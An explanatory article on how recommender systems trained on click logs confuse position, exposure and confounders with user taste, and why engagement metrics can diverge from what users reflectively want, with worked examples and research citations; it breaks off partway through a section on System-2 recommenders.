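# When recommender systems predict clicks but misread preferences: new users, new items and changing sessions

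## What a recommender learns from its click log

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show each person out of a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Video apps, music services, online shops and news feeds use them. Many learn from a click log, which records what the app showed, to whom, where on the screen, and whether the person clicked. Engineers train a statistical model to predict those clicks, and the app shows each person the items the model scores highest.

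People click for different reasons. A film may appeal to them, it may have appeared in the top left corner, where people tend to look, or its title may have promised something the film does not deliver. A model can predict clicks well without separating these reasons, and this does little harm while circumstances stay the same. It does more harm when a new user opens the app, when an item is too new to have any clicks, or when someone changes their mind during a visit about what they want.

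### One recommendation from start to finish

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube collection of billions of videos. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reports a load of more than 400,000 requests a second, each of which must be answered in less than half a second. A recommender with so many videos and so little time can't examine each one closely, so it usually works in stages. A retrieval model cuts the catalogue down to a list of candidates. A pre-ranking model shortens the list using little computation, a ranking model scores what remains, and a last step may rearrange the top of the list so that the page works as a whole. Tencent's *TGR* (2026) describes this cascade as the design that industrial recommenders have shared for a decade.

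The models in the cascade use different information. *OneMall* (2026), also from Kuaishou, describes a typical pipeline in which the retrieval model uses only separate user and item features. The ranking model also uses features that combine the two, such as the user's recent purchases with the same tag as the candidate item, and its predictions are much more accurate. It predicts several user responses at once, and the system combines those predictions into a single score for sorting.

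The app now fills the screen with thumbnails, and the viewer scrolls past some and clicks one. Each item shown counts as an exposure, whether or not the viewer noticed it. Every exposure becomes a training example that pairs the features with the viewer's response. OneRec, the system that the Kuaishou report describes, trains on about 18 billion examples a day. The logging policy is the rule that chose which items to show while the log accumulated. It is usually an earlier version of the recommender, so a new model learns from the choices people made among items that an older model selected.

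Companies have begun to replace the cascade. OneRec uses a single network that generates a short code for the next video, and ByteDance's *OneTrans-V2* (2026) runs one model across retrieval, pre-ranking and final ranking. Many of these generative models still handle retrieval. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several that pass between 100 and 1,500 candidates to a separate ranker. The new architecture does not change where the data come from. The *OneRec Technical Report* acknowledges that pre-training fits the model only to items that the older recommender had shown, which limits what it can learn.

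### What the training objective rewards

The usual objective is maximum likelihood, which means setting the model's parameters so that the recorded clicks come out as probable as possible. For a model that predicts click or no click, write y = 1 for a click, y = 0 for none, and p for the predicted probability of a click. Each exposure then contributes

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

and training pushes the sum of these terms as high as it will go. A generative model has a similar objective, the log-probability of the item that the user went on to click, given the user's history and context. He and colleagues train YouTube's retrieval model this way, with one refinement: a handcrafted reward for each click decides how often that click enters the training sample.

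Suppose the app shows a cooking video 1,000 times to people who look alike in the data, and 80 of them click. The log-likelihood is 80 log p + 920 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.08. This estimate is the same whether those 80 people love cooking, clicked because the video was at the top of the page, or were misled by the thumbnail. Training fits the model to click frequencies in the situations that the logging policy created. Any feature that improves this fit improves the objective, even if it has nothing to do with why people clicked.

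A model can even fit its data perfectly and still make useless recommendations. Zhu, Ma and Li (2023) retell an example with film ratings in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*. Two people love horror and hate romance, and two others have the opposite taste. Since people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, the data contain only five-star ratings. A model that predicts five stars for every person and every film maximises the likelihood of these data, but it will recommend horror films to the romance lovers.

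Engineers know about this limit. *Dual-Rerank* (2026), on the ordering of results in Kuaishou's video search, describes supervised training as stable but says it fits the model only to the biases in what users were previously shown. OneRec therefore adds a phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes videos and a second model grades them, so it can learn from videos the old system didn't show. But the grading model learned from recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes and long views, so its grades still don't reveal why people behaved that way.

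### Why a missing click is ambiguous

A click at least shows that the person encountered the item. If there is no click, the person may have seen the item and declined it, the app may have displayed it where the person never looked, or the app may not have displayed it at all. Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015) point out in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* that many methods nevertheless treat every unclicked item as disliked.

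Their alternative adds a hidden variable for whether the user was aware of the item, and infers awareness and taste together. In a simplified example, if a user has an even chance of noticing an item and a 40% chance of clicking it once noticed, a missing click lowers the probability that the user noticed it from 50% to 37.5%. If the chance of clicking is only 2%, that probability barely changes. So when an item looks like a good match but gets no click, the model attributes the missing click partly to lack of awareness and treats it as weaker evidence against the item. On four datasets, this approach equalled or beat the leading method of the time. It depends on the model's estimate of taste, however, and when several combinations of taste and awareness fit a log equally well, neither can be determined from that log.

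A commercial log can record which items the app displayed but rarely where people looked, so researchers have used eye tracking. In *Riding the Carousel* (2025), de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues analysed recordings of 87 people choosing films on a desktop page modelled on Netflix, with ten rows of films and five visible at a time in each row. First glances clustered at the top left. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026), Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis counted glances on 2,375 screens from the same study. People looked at the top-left film on 90.82% of screens and at the fifth film in the sixth row on 1,097 screens, or 46%. In more than half of the cases where that second film wasn't clicked, the person had never looked at it.

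Attention does not explain the whole effect of position either. Among people who looked at the film in the second column, 3.9% clicked it when its row was at the top of the page and 1.3% when its row was sixth. The order of the rows was random, so the films in the two places should have been about equally attractive on average. Kang and colleagues found a significant difference in two of the five columns they tested. The study used only 30 distinct screens, so some of the gap may come from which films happened to appear in each place. Still, the result casts doubt on any model that assumes position has no effect once a person has looked at an item.

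Treating missing clicks as rejections can measurably harm recommendations. Chen and colleagues studied generative recommenders that receive a round of reinforcement learning after their initial training. For each user, the model samples 16 candidates, and when the logged next item is among them, training rewards that item and penalises the other 15. On a dataset of office products, a standard score for the quality of the first ten results rose from 11.59% to 12.55%, but the share of test cases in which the correct next item appeared among the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. A test of only the first ten results would not have shown this decline. The penalised candidates were often items that similar users chose next, and they dropped out of those users' lists.

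### Behaviour cloning and the brake light

Robotics researchers met a related problem when they taught machines by example. In behaviour cloning, a model learns from recorded examples to predict what an expert did from what the expert saw. This is ordinary supervised learning, as is training a recommender on clicks.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard warning that a model can fit its training data well and still fail in use. In its thought experiment, two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One gets a picture of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low error on the recordings, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network that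 gets the full picture learns to brake when the light is on. When that network drives alone, no human brakes to turn on the light, so the car doesn't stop for pedestrians.

Causal confusion is the name for this mistake, in which a model treats a correlate of an action as its cause. The real cause is the hazard on the road, which, as *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) puts it in formal terms, is a hidden confounder behind both the braking and the light. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) states the difference in probabilities. Given that an observer sees the light on, the probability that the driver is braking is close to 1. If somebody switched the light on by hand, the probability of braking would stay at its ordinary low level:

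P(brake | light on) ≈ 1, but P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake) ≪ 1

where "do" marks a value that someone has set instead of merely observed. De Haan and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that setting the light and watching the driver would expose the error at once.

In an experiment with the video game Pong, they added a small number to the screen to show the player's previous move. The cloned player then predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse. They also reproduce earlier results from a realistic driving simulator. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When it controlled the car, it covered about half the distance that the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). In both cases, the model that did better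 on the usual test with held-out recordings did worse when it played or drove, which should worry anyone who approves a recommender based on such a test.

In one especially common form of the error, a model repeats the expert's previous action because consecutive actions are alike in most recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with this problem.

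### How far the comparison goes

Screen position can play the same role as the brake light. An earlier model put the items it scored highest at the top, where people look, so position predicts clicks partly for reasons unrelated to a given user's taste. That part of the prediction fails when a new policy moves the items. The likely counterpart of the copycat problem is a recommender that repeats the user's last click. Zhu and colleagues draw the matching distinction for recommenders, between how a user responds to items they were observed to encounter, which a model fitted to a log estimates, and how they would respond if the app made them encounter those items, which is what the app needs to predict.

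The comparison with a cloned driver is loose in other respects. The cloned driver replaces the human one, whereas a recommender predicts what the user will click in order to choose what to show. Bonner and Vasile (2017) stress in *Causal Embeddings for Recommendation* that recommendations are often meant to change behaviour, for instance to bring about a purchase that would not otherwise have happened. Agreement with past behaviour is a poor measure of whether they succeed. Braking for a pedestrian is also plainly right, whereas a user may regret a click a minute later. A cloned car can drift into situations its human teacher never met, but this does not alter the recordings it learned from. A recommender's choices determine what goes into its next training set, and this feedback can entrench an early mistake.

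### From click to appeal, and from appeal to preference

Recommending well from a click log requires two inferences. The first is from clicks to appeal, meaning how strongly an item attracts a particular user once they notice it. Clicks also depend on the item's position, how often it was shown and whether the user noticed it, which makes appeal harder to infer. The second inference is from appeal to preference, meaning what the user would want on reflection. A sensational title may attract a viewer to a video they end up resenting, a conflict that some researchers model as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Habit and convenience also make preference harder to infer. Zhu and colleagues contrast a person who eats at the nearest fast-food shop to save time with one who crosses town for a hot-pot restaurant. Both visits look the same in a log, but only the second is much help in predicting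 where the person will want to eat after moving house.

More behavioural data helps a recommender estimate preferences but doesn't fully reveal them. He and colleagues compared their new YouTube retrieval model with the existing one on long videos. The new model's recommendations had a 42% higher click rate, and viewers watched a 32% larger fraction of each video but 28% fewer minutes. A shift towards shorter videos would produce this pattern, and whether viewers were better off depends on what they wanted. The *OneRec Technical Report* says that Kuaishou has hundreds of competing goals and that there is no settled definition of a good recommendation.

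These errors can go unnoticed for a long time with regular users and established items, because the same correlations recur every day and the predictions remain accurate. They become visible when the history is sparse or misleading. *TGR* identifies requests with little history, rarely chosen items and ambiguous intent as the hard cases for models built on patterns of past behaviour.

Cold start means recommending with little or no interaction history. For a new user, the model has to rely on other people's clicks, which depend partly on where the items were placed and how often the app displayed them. A new item has no clicks because the app has not shown it. If the model treats missing clicks as a lack of appeal, it will score the item low, so the app will not show the item or collect the evidence that would correct the score.

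In a volatile session, the system may have plenty of history, but earlier clicks are poor evidence for the next choice because the user's purpose is unclear or changes. The viewer who opened the app after dinner might look up how to fix a dripping tap, then hand the phone to a child who wants cartoons. A model that has learned to continue the pattern of the last few clicks will recommend more plumbing videos to the child.

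## Separating what users like from what they were shown

To infer an item's appeal from its clicks, an engineer has to remove the effect of where the app placed it. This is possible with some logs but not others, however large they are. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform for short one-off jobs, where users were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the first. But the platform had not randomised the order, so the recommendations at the top may also have suited people better. The paper therefore describes the drop without claiming that position caused it.

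### Two explanations for the same clicks

A quantity is identifiable when the data fix its value, so that no different value fits them equally well. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, ask when this holds for the additive two-tower model, a common industrial method of correcting for position. The model has two parts. The relevance tower scores how well an item suits a user or a search ("relevance" is the field's word for appeal), and the bias tower scores the circumstances of display, chiefly position. The model adds the two scores:

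P(click) = σ(position effect + relevance), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, −1 becomes 26.9% and −2 becomes 11.9%. After training, the app drops the learned position part and ranks items by relevance alone. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names a YouTube ranker and a system called PAL among those that do this. If training has attributed part of an item's effect to its position, the ranking leaves that part out.

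Suppose an app always shows item A first and item B second. B is more appealing, but being in second place lowers its score by 1. A model might instead assume that position has no effect and that both items are equally appealing.

| | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of first place, second place | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Relevance of A, B | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Predicted clicks with A first and B second | A 26.9%, B 26.9% | A 26.9%, B 26.9% |
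| Predicted clicks after a swap | A 11.9%, B 50% | A 26.9%, B 26.9% |

Both models fit the log perfectly. A third model, in which second place raises the score by 1 and B has a relevance of −2, fits it equally well but ranks A above B. So the log is compatible with any ordering of the two items. Ten million more exposures in the same order would not change this, but a few hundred in the opposite order would. If the app swapped the items and showed each one 200 times, the true model would predict about 24 clicks for A and 100 for B, while the rival would predict about 54 for each.

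The older position-based click model has the same weakness. It estimates the chance of a click by multiplying the chance that people look at a position by the chance that they find the item attractive. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) note that many combinations of the two usually explain the same clicks. Their version returns a distribution of plausible values for each factor instead of a single number. However, they show that, in theory, their training objective is highest when each distribution shrinks to a single best-fitting point, so they offer the distributions only as a heuristic. A model may still report high confidence in an item's attractiveness even when the click log doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

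### Which swaps a log needs

Suppose A had also sometimes appeared second in the log, with a click rate of 11.9% there. Its total score would have fallen from −1 to −2, so second place must lower the score by 1. B's total score in second place was −1, so we could infer that its relevance is 0 even though B never moved.

A chain of such comparisons can cover a whole page. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a test, using a graph with a point for each position and a line between two points whenever the same item appeared in both positions for the same search. Relevance can be identified from the log if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path leads from every point to every other. The paper proves this for models that multiply the two factors, and Hager and colleagues extend it to models that add them. In the additive model, relevance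 scores are determined only up to a constant, because adding a constant to every score and subtracting it from every position effect changes no prediction. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, and engineers usually fix it by setting the effect of first place to zero. Both models in the table follow that convention, so the choice of constant cannot distinguish them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues trained three standard methods in a simulation where the graph was split into two disconnected parts. All three predicted clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates had correlations of only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83 with true relevance. A swap that connected the two parts raised all three correlations to at least 0.98. Collecting more clicks without the swap did not help.

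Large real logs can also fail the test. TianGong-ST, a public log of web searches, has 20,704 display conditions when both position and result type are counted, and its graph splits into 2,900 disconnected pieces. On two other datasets, positions alone formed a connected graph, but adding 20 simulated context types to one, or 200 to the other, disconnected it. Recording in more detail how the app displayed each item may be more realistic, but it also requires more swaps.

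Joining K pieces takes K − 1 swaps, and some need far fewer exposures than others. Let r be the chance that people find the item attractive, and let o₁ and o₂ be the chances that they look at the two positions. For a given precision, the number of exposures is proportional to

1/(r·o₁) + 1/(r·o₂) − 2

Moving an item between two positions shows how position affects clicks, and this takes the fewest exposures with popular items near the top of the page. Suppose half of people find an item attractive, and it moves between positions that 100% and 50% of people look at. An item that only 10% find attractive, moved between positions that 20% and 10% look at, needs 37 times as many exposures to measure the effect equally precisely.

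When swaps are impossible, an engineer can assume that two similar positions have the same effect and merge their points. In the two-piece simulation, merging gave a correlation of 0.975. The error grows with the real difference between the merged positions, so merging ninth and tenth place is safer than merging first and fourth.

### Using similar items instead of identical ones

In a recommender, relevance depends on both the user and the item, and the same user-item pair seldom appears in several positions. Hager and colleagues show that if the relevance tower uses features, such as a video's topic and length, two similar videos shown in different positions can substitute for one video shown in both.

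Their proof limits how much a rival model can get away with. Write Δ for the amount that a rival moves from relevance to the effect of a given position. In the table, Δ is 0 for first place and 1 for second. If items with features x₁ and x₂ appeared in two positions, the values of Δ for those positions can differ by at most

2L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of features and L limits how fast relevance can change as features change. The closer the match, the less room the rival has. If near matches connect all the positions, a single Δ must apply to the whole page, approximately, and a shift of that kind is harmless.

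Both requirements are hard to meet. Every added feature makes close matches rarer, and a deep network may give very different scores to items with almost the same features. Other display effects multiply the number of conditions to connect, so five positions, three content types and two kinds of device make 30. When randomised data are unavailable, Hager and colleagues suggest fewer features and simpler networks, although they acknowledge that too simple a model will represent users inaccurately.

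The comparison also assumes that items with similar recorded features have similar appeal. But if the old ranker put one cooking video first and a similar one fifth because of something the log doesn't record, such as a famous presenter, the model may wrongly attribute the presenter's effect to first place.

### How a good ranking amplifies a model's errors

Researchers had noticed that two-tower models got worse as the system that collected their clicks, called the logging policy, got better. Hager and colleagues trace the problem to the way training balances errors. For each position, training adjusts the position effect until the prediction errors there sum to zero, with each error weighted by how often the logging policy showed that item there. If the model can match the true click probabilities exactly, every error is zero and the weights don't matter. The logging policy then has no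 influence, provided the log contains enough information to identify the model.

A new model can overestimate how much the top position increases clicks if it lacks information the old ranker used. Suppose the old ranker used data on which videos had famous presenters to put those videos first, and the new model doesn't have that data. The top position then gets more clicks than the new model's features can explain, and training can close the gap by raising the estimated effect of first place. This error grows the more consistently the old ranker put those videos at the top.

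Hager and colleagues tested the theory on a dataset from Microsoft's search engine Bing, with 31,531 searches and 136 features per result. They simulated a million training sessions with known position effects, and varied how often the simulated system shuffled the results instead of using its fixed ranking. When the model matched the simulated users, the results agreed with the theory. A model with a separate relevance score for every search and result failed under a fixed ranking but succeeded at every level of shuffling they tried. Models that used features succeeded even under the fixed ranking.

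Hager and colleagues then tested models with three flaws. One model fitted straight lines to curved relationships, another had only 100 of the 136 features that the ranker had used, and the third learned from rankings that followed human experts' labels directly. All three produced wrong estimates of the position effects, and the errors grew as the system shuffled results less. Some error remained even when every ranking was random. The third flaw also partly explains the original puzzle. Earlier experiments had simulated a strong ranker by sorting results by the experts' labels, which the available features can't fully predict. Replacing that ranker with a network trained on the labels made the decline much smaller.

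Their remedy weights each training example by 1 divided by its propensity, the probability that the logging policy showed that item in that position. If a video appeared first 900 times and fifth 100 times, the weights are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, so each position counts as 1,000 exposures. As long as the system had shuffled the results somewhat, the weighted models reached the same position estimates regardless of how much it had shuffled them. The errors due to the flaws themselves remained. Under a fixed ranking, the weights had no effect, because weighting cannot supply data about positions where an item was never shown. Propensities were easy to obtain in the simulation by counting how often each result appeared in each position, but Hager and colleagues say that estimating them is a challenge in its own right.

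Methods that correct for an item's position in a list have a mixed record on real data. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, 2024) tested standard methods on a log from the Chinese search engine Baidu. They reliably improved click prediction but did not consistently improve rankings as experts judged them.

### Leaving out a feature the old system used

A missing feature can bias a model's estimates even when position has no effect. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses once the data are divided into groups. In the paper's example, people who drink more champagne live longer on average, but among people with the same income, those who drink more die sooner. Income is a confounder because it affects both champagne drinking and length of life,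 so an analysis that ignores it gets the effect of champagne backwards.

In a recommender, the corresponding confounder is a feature that affects both what the system shows and whether people click. Suppose half of an app's users are football fans. Fans click a football clip 30% of the time and other people 2% of the time, while everyone clicks a comedy clip 20% of the time. The old system uses data identifying the fans to show football to 90% of them and 10% of the others, and comedy to the rest. In the log, football has a click rate of 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% = 27.2%, against 20% for comedy. A new model trained on this log without the data identifying fans will recommend football to everybody and get a click rate of 16%, when recommending comedy would have gotten 20%.

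The correct calculation averages over the missing feature as it occurs among users, not as it occurs among the people whom the old system chose. Write a for the item shown, x₁ for the features that the new model keeps and x₂ for the one it drops:

P(click | do(a), x₁) = Σ P(click | a, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | x₁), summing over the values of x₂

As in the brake-light example, "do" means that someone sets the value, here by choosing the item. If the old system never used x₂, an ordinary model fitted without x₂ gives the same answer. The mistake is easy to miss because a training procedure can work for months and then fail after a change somewhere else.

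Merkov and colleagues simulate such a case. A team adds a feature to its recommender, finds it too expensive to run, and removes it. The next model learns from a day when the system still used the feature, and the click rate drops. A day later, the log contains only choices made without the feature, and the click rate recovers. In an A/B test, where two versions of the system serve different users, the problem can last as long as the test if both versions train on a shared log, because the version without the feature keeps learning from choices made with it. Training each version on its own log fixes this but gives each version less data.

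Dividing the work between teams can have the same effect. One team may predict clicks and another sales after a click, each using its own features, while the system chooses items by multiplying the two predictions. Each model then lacks features that influenced which items appear in its training data. Merkov and colleagues propose training one model on all the features, then using it to derive a policy simple enough for the company to run.

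One argument is that a recommender can in principle avoid confounding because it had access to all the information behind its choices. This holds only if someone kept that information, since no calculation can average over a feature that is missing from the log. Hager and colleagues, for example, mention undocumented business rules that affected past rankings.

### Separating stable tastes from hidden circumstances

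People's choices also depend on circumstances that nobody records, such as who they are with. Some recommenders infer a hidden "environment" for each user and divide the tastes behind the clicks into those that are stable and those that vary with the environment. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, prove that clicks alone cannot determine this division unless the model's form is restricted in advance. Without such a restriction, two models can divide the tastes differently and still be observationally equivalent, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to every possible set of interactions for every recorded user context.

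A simple example shows why such models exist. Let a person's score for noodle soup be s + e, where s is a stable liking and e is the extra pull of a cold evening. Another model stores the sum t = s + e, treats t as the stable liking, and computes the score from t alone. Its predictions are identical, but its "stable" liking changes with the weather. The general proof allows any reversible mixing of the two parts and any smooth, reversible rescaling of the environment. Since the models' predictions match exactly, no amount of data can distinguish them.

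Wang and colleagues therefore require the environment to follow a standard type of probability distribution, such as a Gaussian, and the environment-sensitive tastes to follow polynomial equations. The distribution's parameters and the equations' coefficients both depend on recorded user features. These restrictions let them apply a theorem from *Identifiable Latent Polynomial Causal Models Through the Lens of Change* (2023) for identifying hidden variables from changes in how they influence one another. Under further conditions, only one division into stable and sensitive tastes is possible, although the sensitive ones can still be reordered and rescaled.

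Some of these conditions are more plausible than others. The recorded features must vary enough, which they might in a log with rich user data. If the environment has five dimensions, each with a Gaussian mean and variance, the theorem requires at least 11 feature values whose effects on those parameters differ in independent ways. The modeler must also choose the right distribution, the right polynomial degree and the right causal order among unobservable tastes, and cannot check those choices directly against real clicks.

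The item scores must also be recoverable from the interactions. One of the test datasets, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 11,400 training-period interactions from 2,145 users, or about five each, spread over 7,189 items. Applying the model to new conditions requires that people with the same recorded features face the same mix of environments in both periods. The Meituan test moves from weekdays to weekends, so this assumption fails if the same person wants different food on Saturday and no recorded feature reflects the change. The model also has no term for exposure, so it may treat an effect of what the app showed as a user's taste.

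The system beat 13 others on all 12 measures of ranking under changed conditions, by up to 25.6%, and removing either restriction made it worse. But models with different divisions can predict equally well, so good rankings can't confirm that the system found the right division. In simulated data, where the true hidden variables were known, their average correlation with the inferred ones was 0.64 when the features varied enough and 0.55 when they did not.

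An experiment outside recommendation gives another reason for caution. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a box with a coloured light, two polarising filters and a camera, and tested whether three methods of this general kind could recover the settings from the camera images and sensor readings. None did so consistently. One achieved a correlation of 0.89 with the true settings on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones, probably because real cameras and lights are noisy. Wang and colleagues' system was not tested, but human tastes are probably no easier to recover than the box's settings. An engineer could reasonably use such a model for its predictions without relying on it to identify which tastes are stable.

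### How to audit a click log

In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined KuaiRand, a public log from Kuaishou in which the app sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one. They compared ordinary and random exposures for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio (time watched divided by the video's length, capped at 1) was 0.336 for ordinary recommendations and 0.133 for random ones. They also ranked video categories by click rate under each type of exposure, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.44. About 73% of the gap in watch ratio arose within individual videos, so that part reflects differences in who saw them, when, or where in the list. Researchers can't narrow this down further from the log because it omits each video's position and the item that the random one replaced.

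A log that can answer such questions needs at least these fields:

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every item shown, its position, and whether the user clicked | Estimating position effects |
| Device, page layout and item format | Separating other effects of display |
| Version of the logging policy, test group, and business rules in force | Finding swaps and explaining placements |
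| The features that the policy used, with their values at the time | Finding confounders |
| The propensity of each item in each position | Reweighting uneven exposure |
| For random insertions, a flag and the item replaced | Comparing random and ordinary exposures |

With these fields in place, the checks can run in order:

1. List the display conditions that matter, and draw the graph that connects them. Count an item as a link between two positions only if comparable users saw it in both, often enough to estimate a click rate. If the app showed a football clip first to fans and fifth to everyone else, the audience changed along with the position. Past A/B tests are a good place to look, because different rankers often put the same item in different places for similar users.
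2. If the graph is in pieces, look for close matches in features or for neighbouring positions that could reasonably be merged. Then train the model several times from different random starting points. If the runs predict clicks equally well but rank items differently, the log probably doesn't identify relevance.
3. Compare the features that the logging policy used with those in the new model. Include any missing ones in training, even if the final system won't use them, and average over them afterwards.
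4. Check whether the model's prediction errors vary with position or with the old ranker's scores. If they do, improve the model first, then consider propensity weights.

New data is needed, rather than more modelling, when the graph stays disconnected and no merger is plausible, or when the old system relied on information that nobody kept. It is also needed when errors still follow the old ranking and that ranking never varied, because weighting can't help there. If only a few pieces of the graph need joining, a handful of well-chosen swaps is enough. Even these may be unwelcome, and *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025), a study of the travel site Viator, notes that live experiments are not always feasible.

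A company that expects to keep asking such questions can collect random exposures continuously. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a video app that, for a small fraction of requests, inserts a random video at a random position and stores the responses separately. Because the videos are chosen at random, those inserted at each position are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a difference in click rates between positions directly measures the effect of position. This works even in a large catalogue, where few individual videos will appear in two positions.

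## Separating what users click from what they want

Suppose an engineer has corrected for position bias and every other effect of display, so that a model's estimates of how strongly each video attracts each user are exact. The model can then predict clicks as well as possible, but it could still fill the screen with videos that people later wish they had skipped, because a video can attract someone without matching their preferences. A language model asked to predict clicks has the same limit, however accurate it is.

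### Two selves, one session length

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party where a guest eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The host can't tell from this behaviour whether the guest loves chips or is hoping that someone will put the bowl out of reach.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's wishes as the user's actual preferences. After each video in a stream, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise it is done and gets no benefit from further videos. The impulsive self wants one more with probability p, and when it does, the user watches the next video even if the reflective self is done. Let v be the average value of a video that the reflective self still wants, and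 W the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.

A session then has two parts. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, each with a net benefit of v − W. The overrun lasts p/(1 − p) videos, each of which costs W. Adding the two parts gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the person doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero. Here are two users for whom v is 3 and W is 1:

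| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| q, the chance of still wanting more | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| p, the chance of continuing on impulse | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wanted videos | 10 | 5 |
| Overrun | 4 | 9 |
| Average session length | 14 | 14 |
| Average net benefit | 10 × 2 − 4 = 16 | 5 × 2 − 9 = 1 |

Both users watch 14 videos on average, but User A gets 16 times as much out of a visit. Their session lengths also have the same distribution, because swapping p and q does not change the probability of any length. The platform therefore could not tell the users apart by session length, even with a million sessions from each.

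User B is close to leaving. If v fell from 3 to 2.7, User A's net benefit would fall to 13 and User B's to −0.5, so User B would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

### When longer sessions make people worse off

In these formulas, each extra wanted video adds v − W to the user's net benefit, and each extra video in the overrun subtracts W. A change to the recommender therefore raises engagement but lowers net benefit when it lengthens sessions overall and the loss from the added overrun exceeds the gain from more or better wanted videos. Raising only p, for example, lengthens sessions and shrinks the net benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the user's net benefit is exactly zero at the value of p that makes sessions longest.

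Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. To see what happens then, let q be 0.9, let W be 1, and let the value of a video rise with p, so that v = 2 + 0.4p:

| p | Average session length | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 4.6 |
| 0.93 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.94 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

Every step from 0 to 0.93 would pass an A/B test that measured session length, although only the first step makes the user better off. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so the harm comes from using engagement as the measure. They also warn against the opposite mistake of treating everything that appeals to impulse as harmful.

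The model assumes that every video comes from the same distribution, that past use doesn't change later tastes as an addiction would, and that the reflective self correctly foresees how a visit will go. The last assumption probably makes the model too optimistic. Someone who underestimates how far a visit will overrun may keep opening an app that leaves them worse off, which the model rules out.

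*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) studies a system that starts without knowing individual tastes and learns them from users' choices. Ranking by predicted engagement can still greatly reduce the value users get, partly because it neglects risky items that a few people would love. Since a page holds several items, the app can place such an item beside popular ones and lose little engagement.

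### Whether any behaviour can reveal preferences

Richer behavioural data than session lengths may not solve the problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can never reveal what a person wants. They describe a person by a set of goals and a "planner", the procedure that turns those goals into choices. An observer sees only the choices, and for any set of goals, some planner would produce exactly those choices.

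A person who watches celebrity gossip every night could be an efficient chooser who loves gossip, a perfectly perverse chooser who hates it, or someone with no goals who follows a fixed routine. This ambiguity remains even if an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so the random swaps that separate appeal from position can't resolve it, because they only reveal more choices. Picking the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd pairs of goals and planner, like the perverse one, are about as simple as any pair that fits the behavior.

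They conclude that an observer must bring in assumptions about how people choose or what they value. Modest assumptions may be enough. Few people would object to assuming that users don't systematically pick what they hate, or that someone who reports regretting a video usually does regret it. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest that a platform could combine a model of behaviour with even a small amount of additional data.

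Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, put this reply into practice in 2024. They infer what users value from when they come back. Each visit makes another visit more likely, partly through impulse and partly through usefulness, and the model assumes that the effect of impulse fades faster. The rate of visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s))], summing over past visits at times s

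Here μ is a constant base rate, α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of further visits that a session triggers through impulse and usefulness, respectively, and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which those effects fade. α₁ depends on how well the session's items match a description of the user's impulsive tastes, and α₂ depends on how well they match a separate description of the user's reflective tastes.

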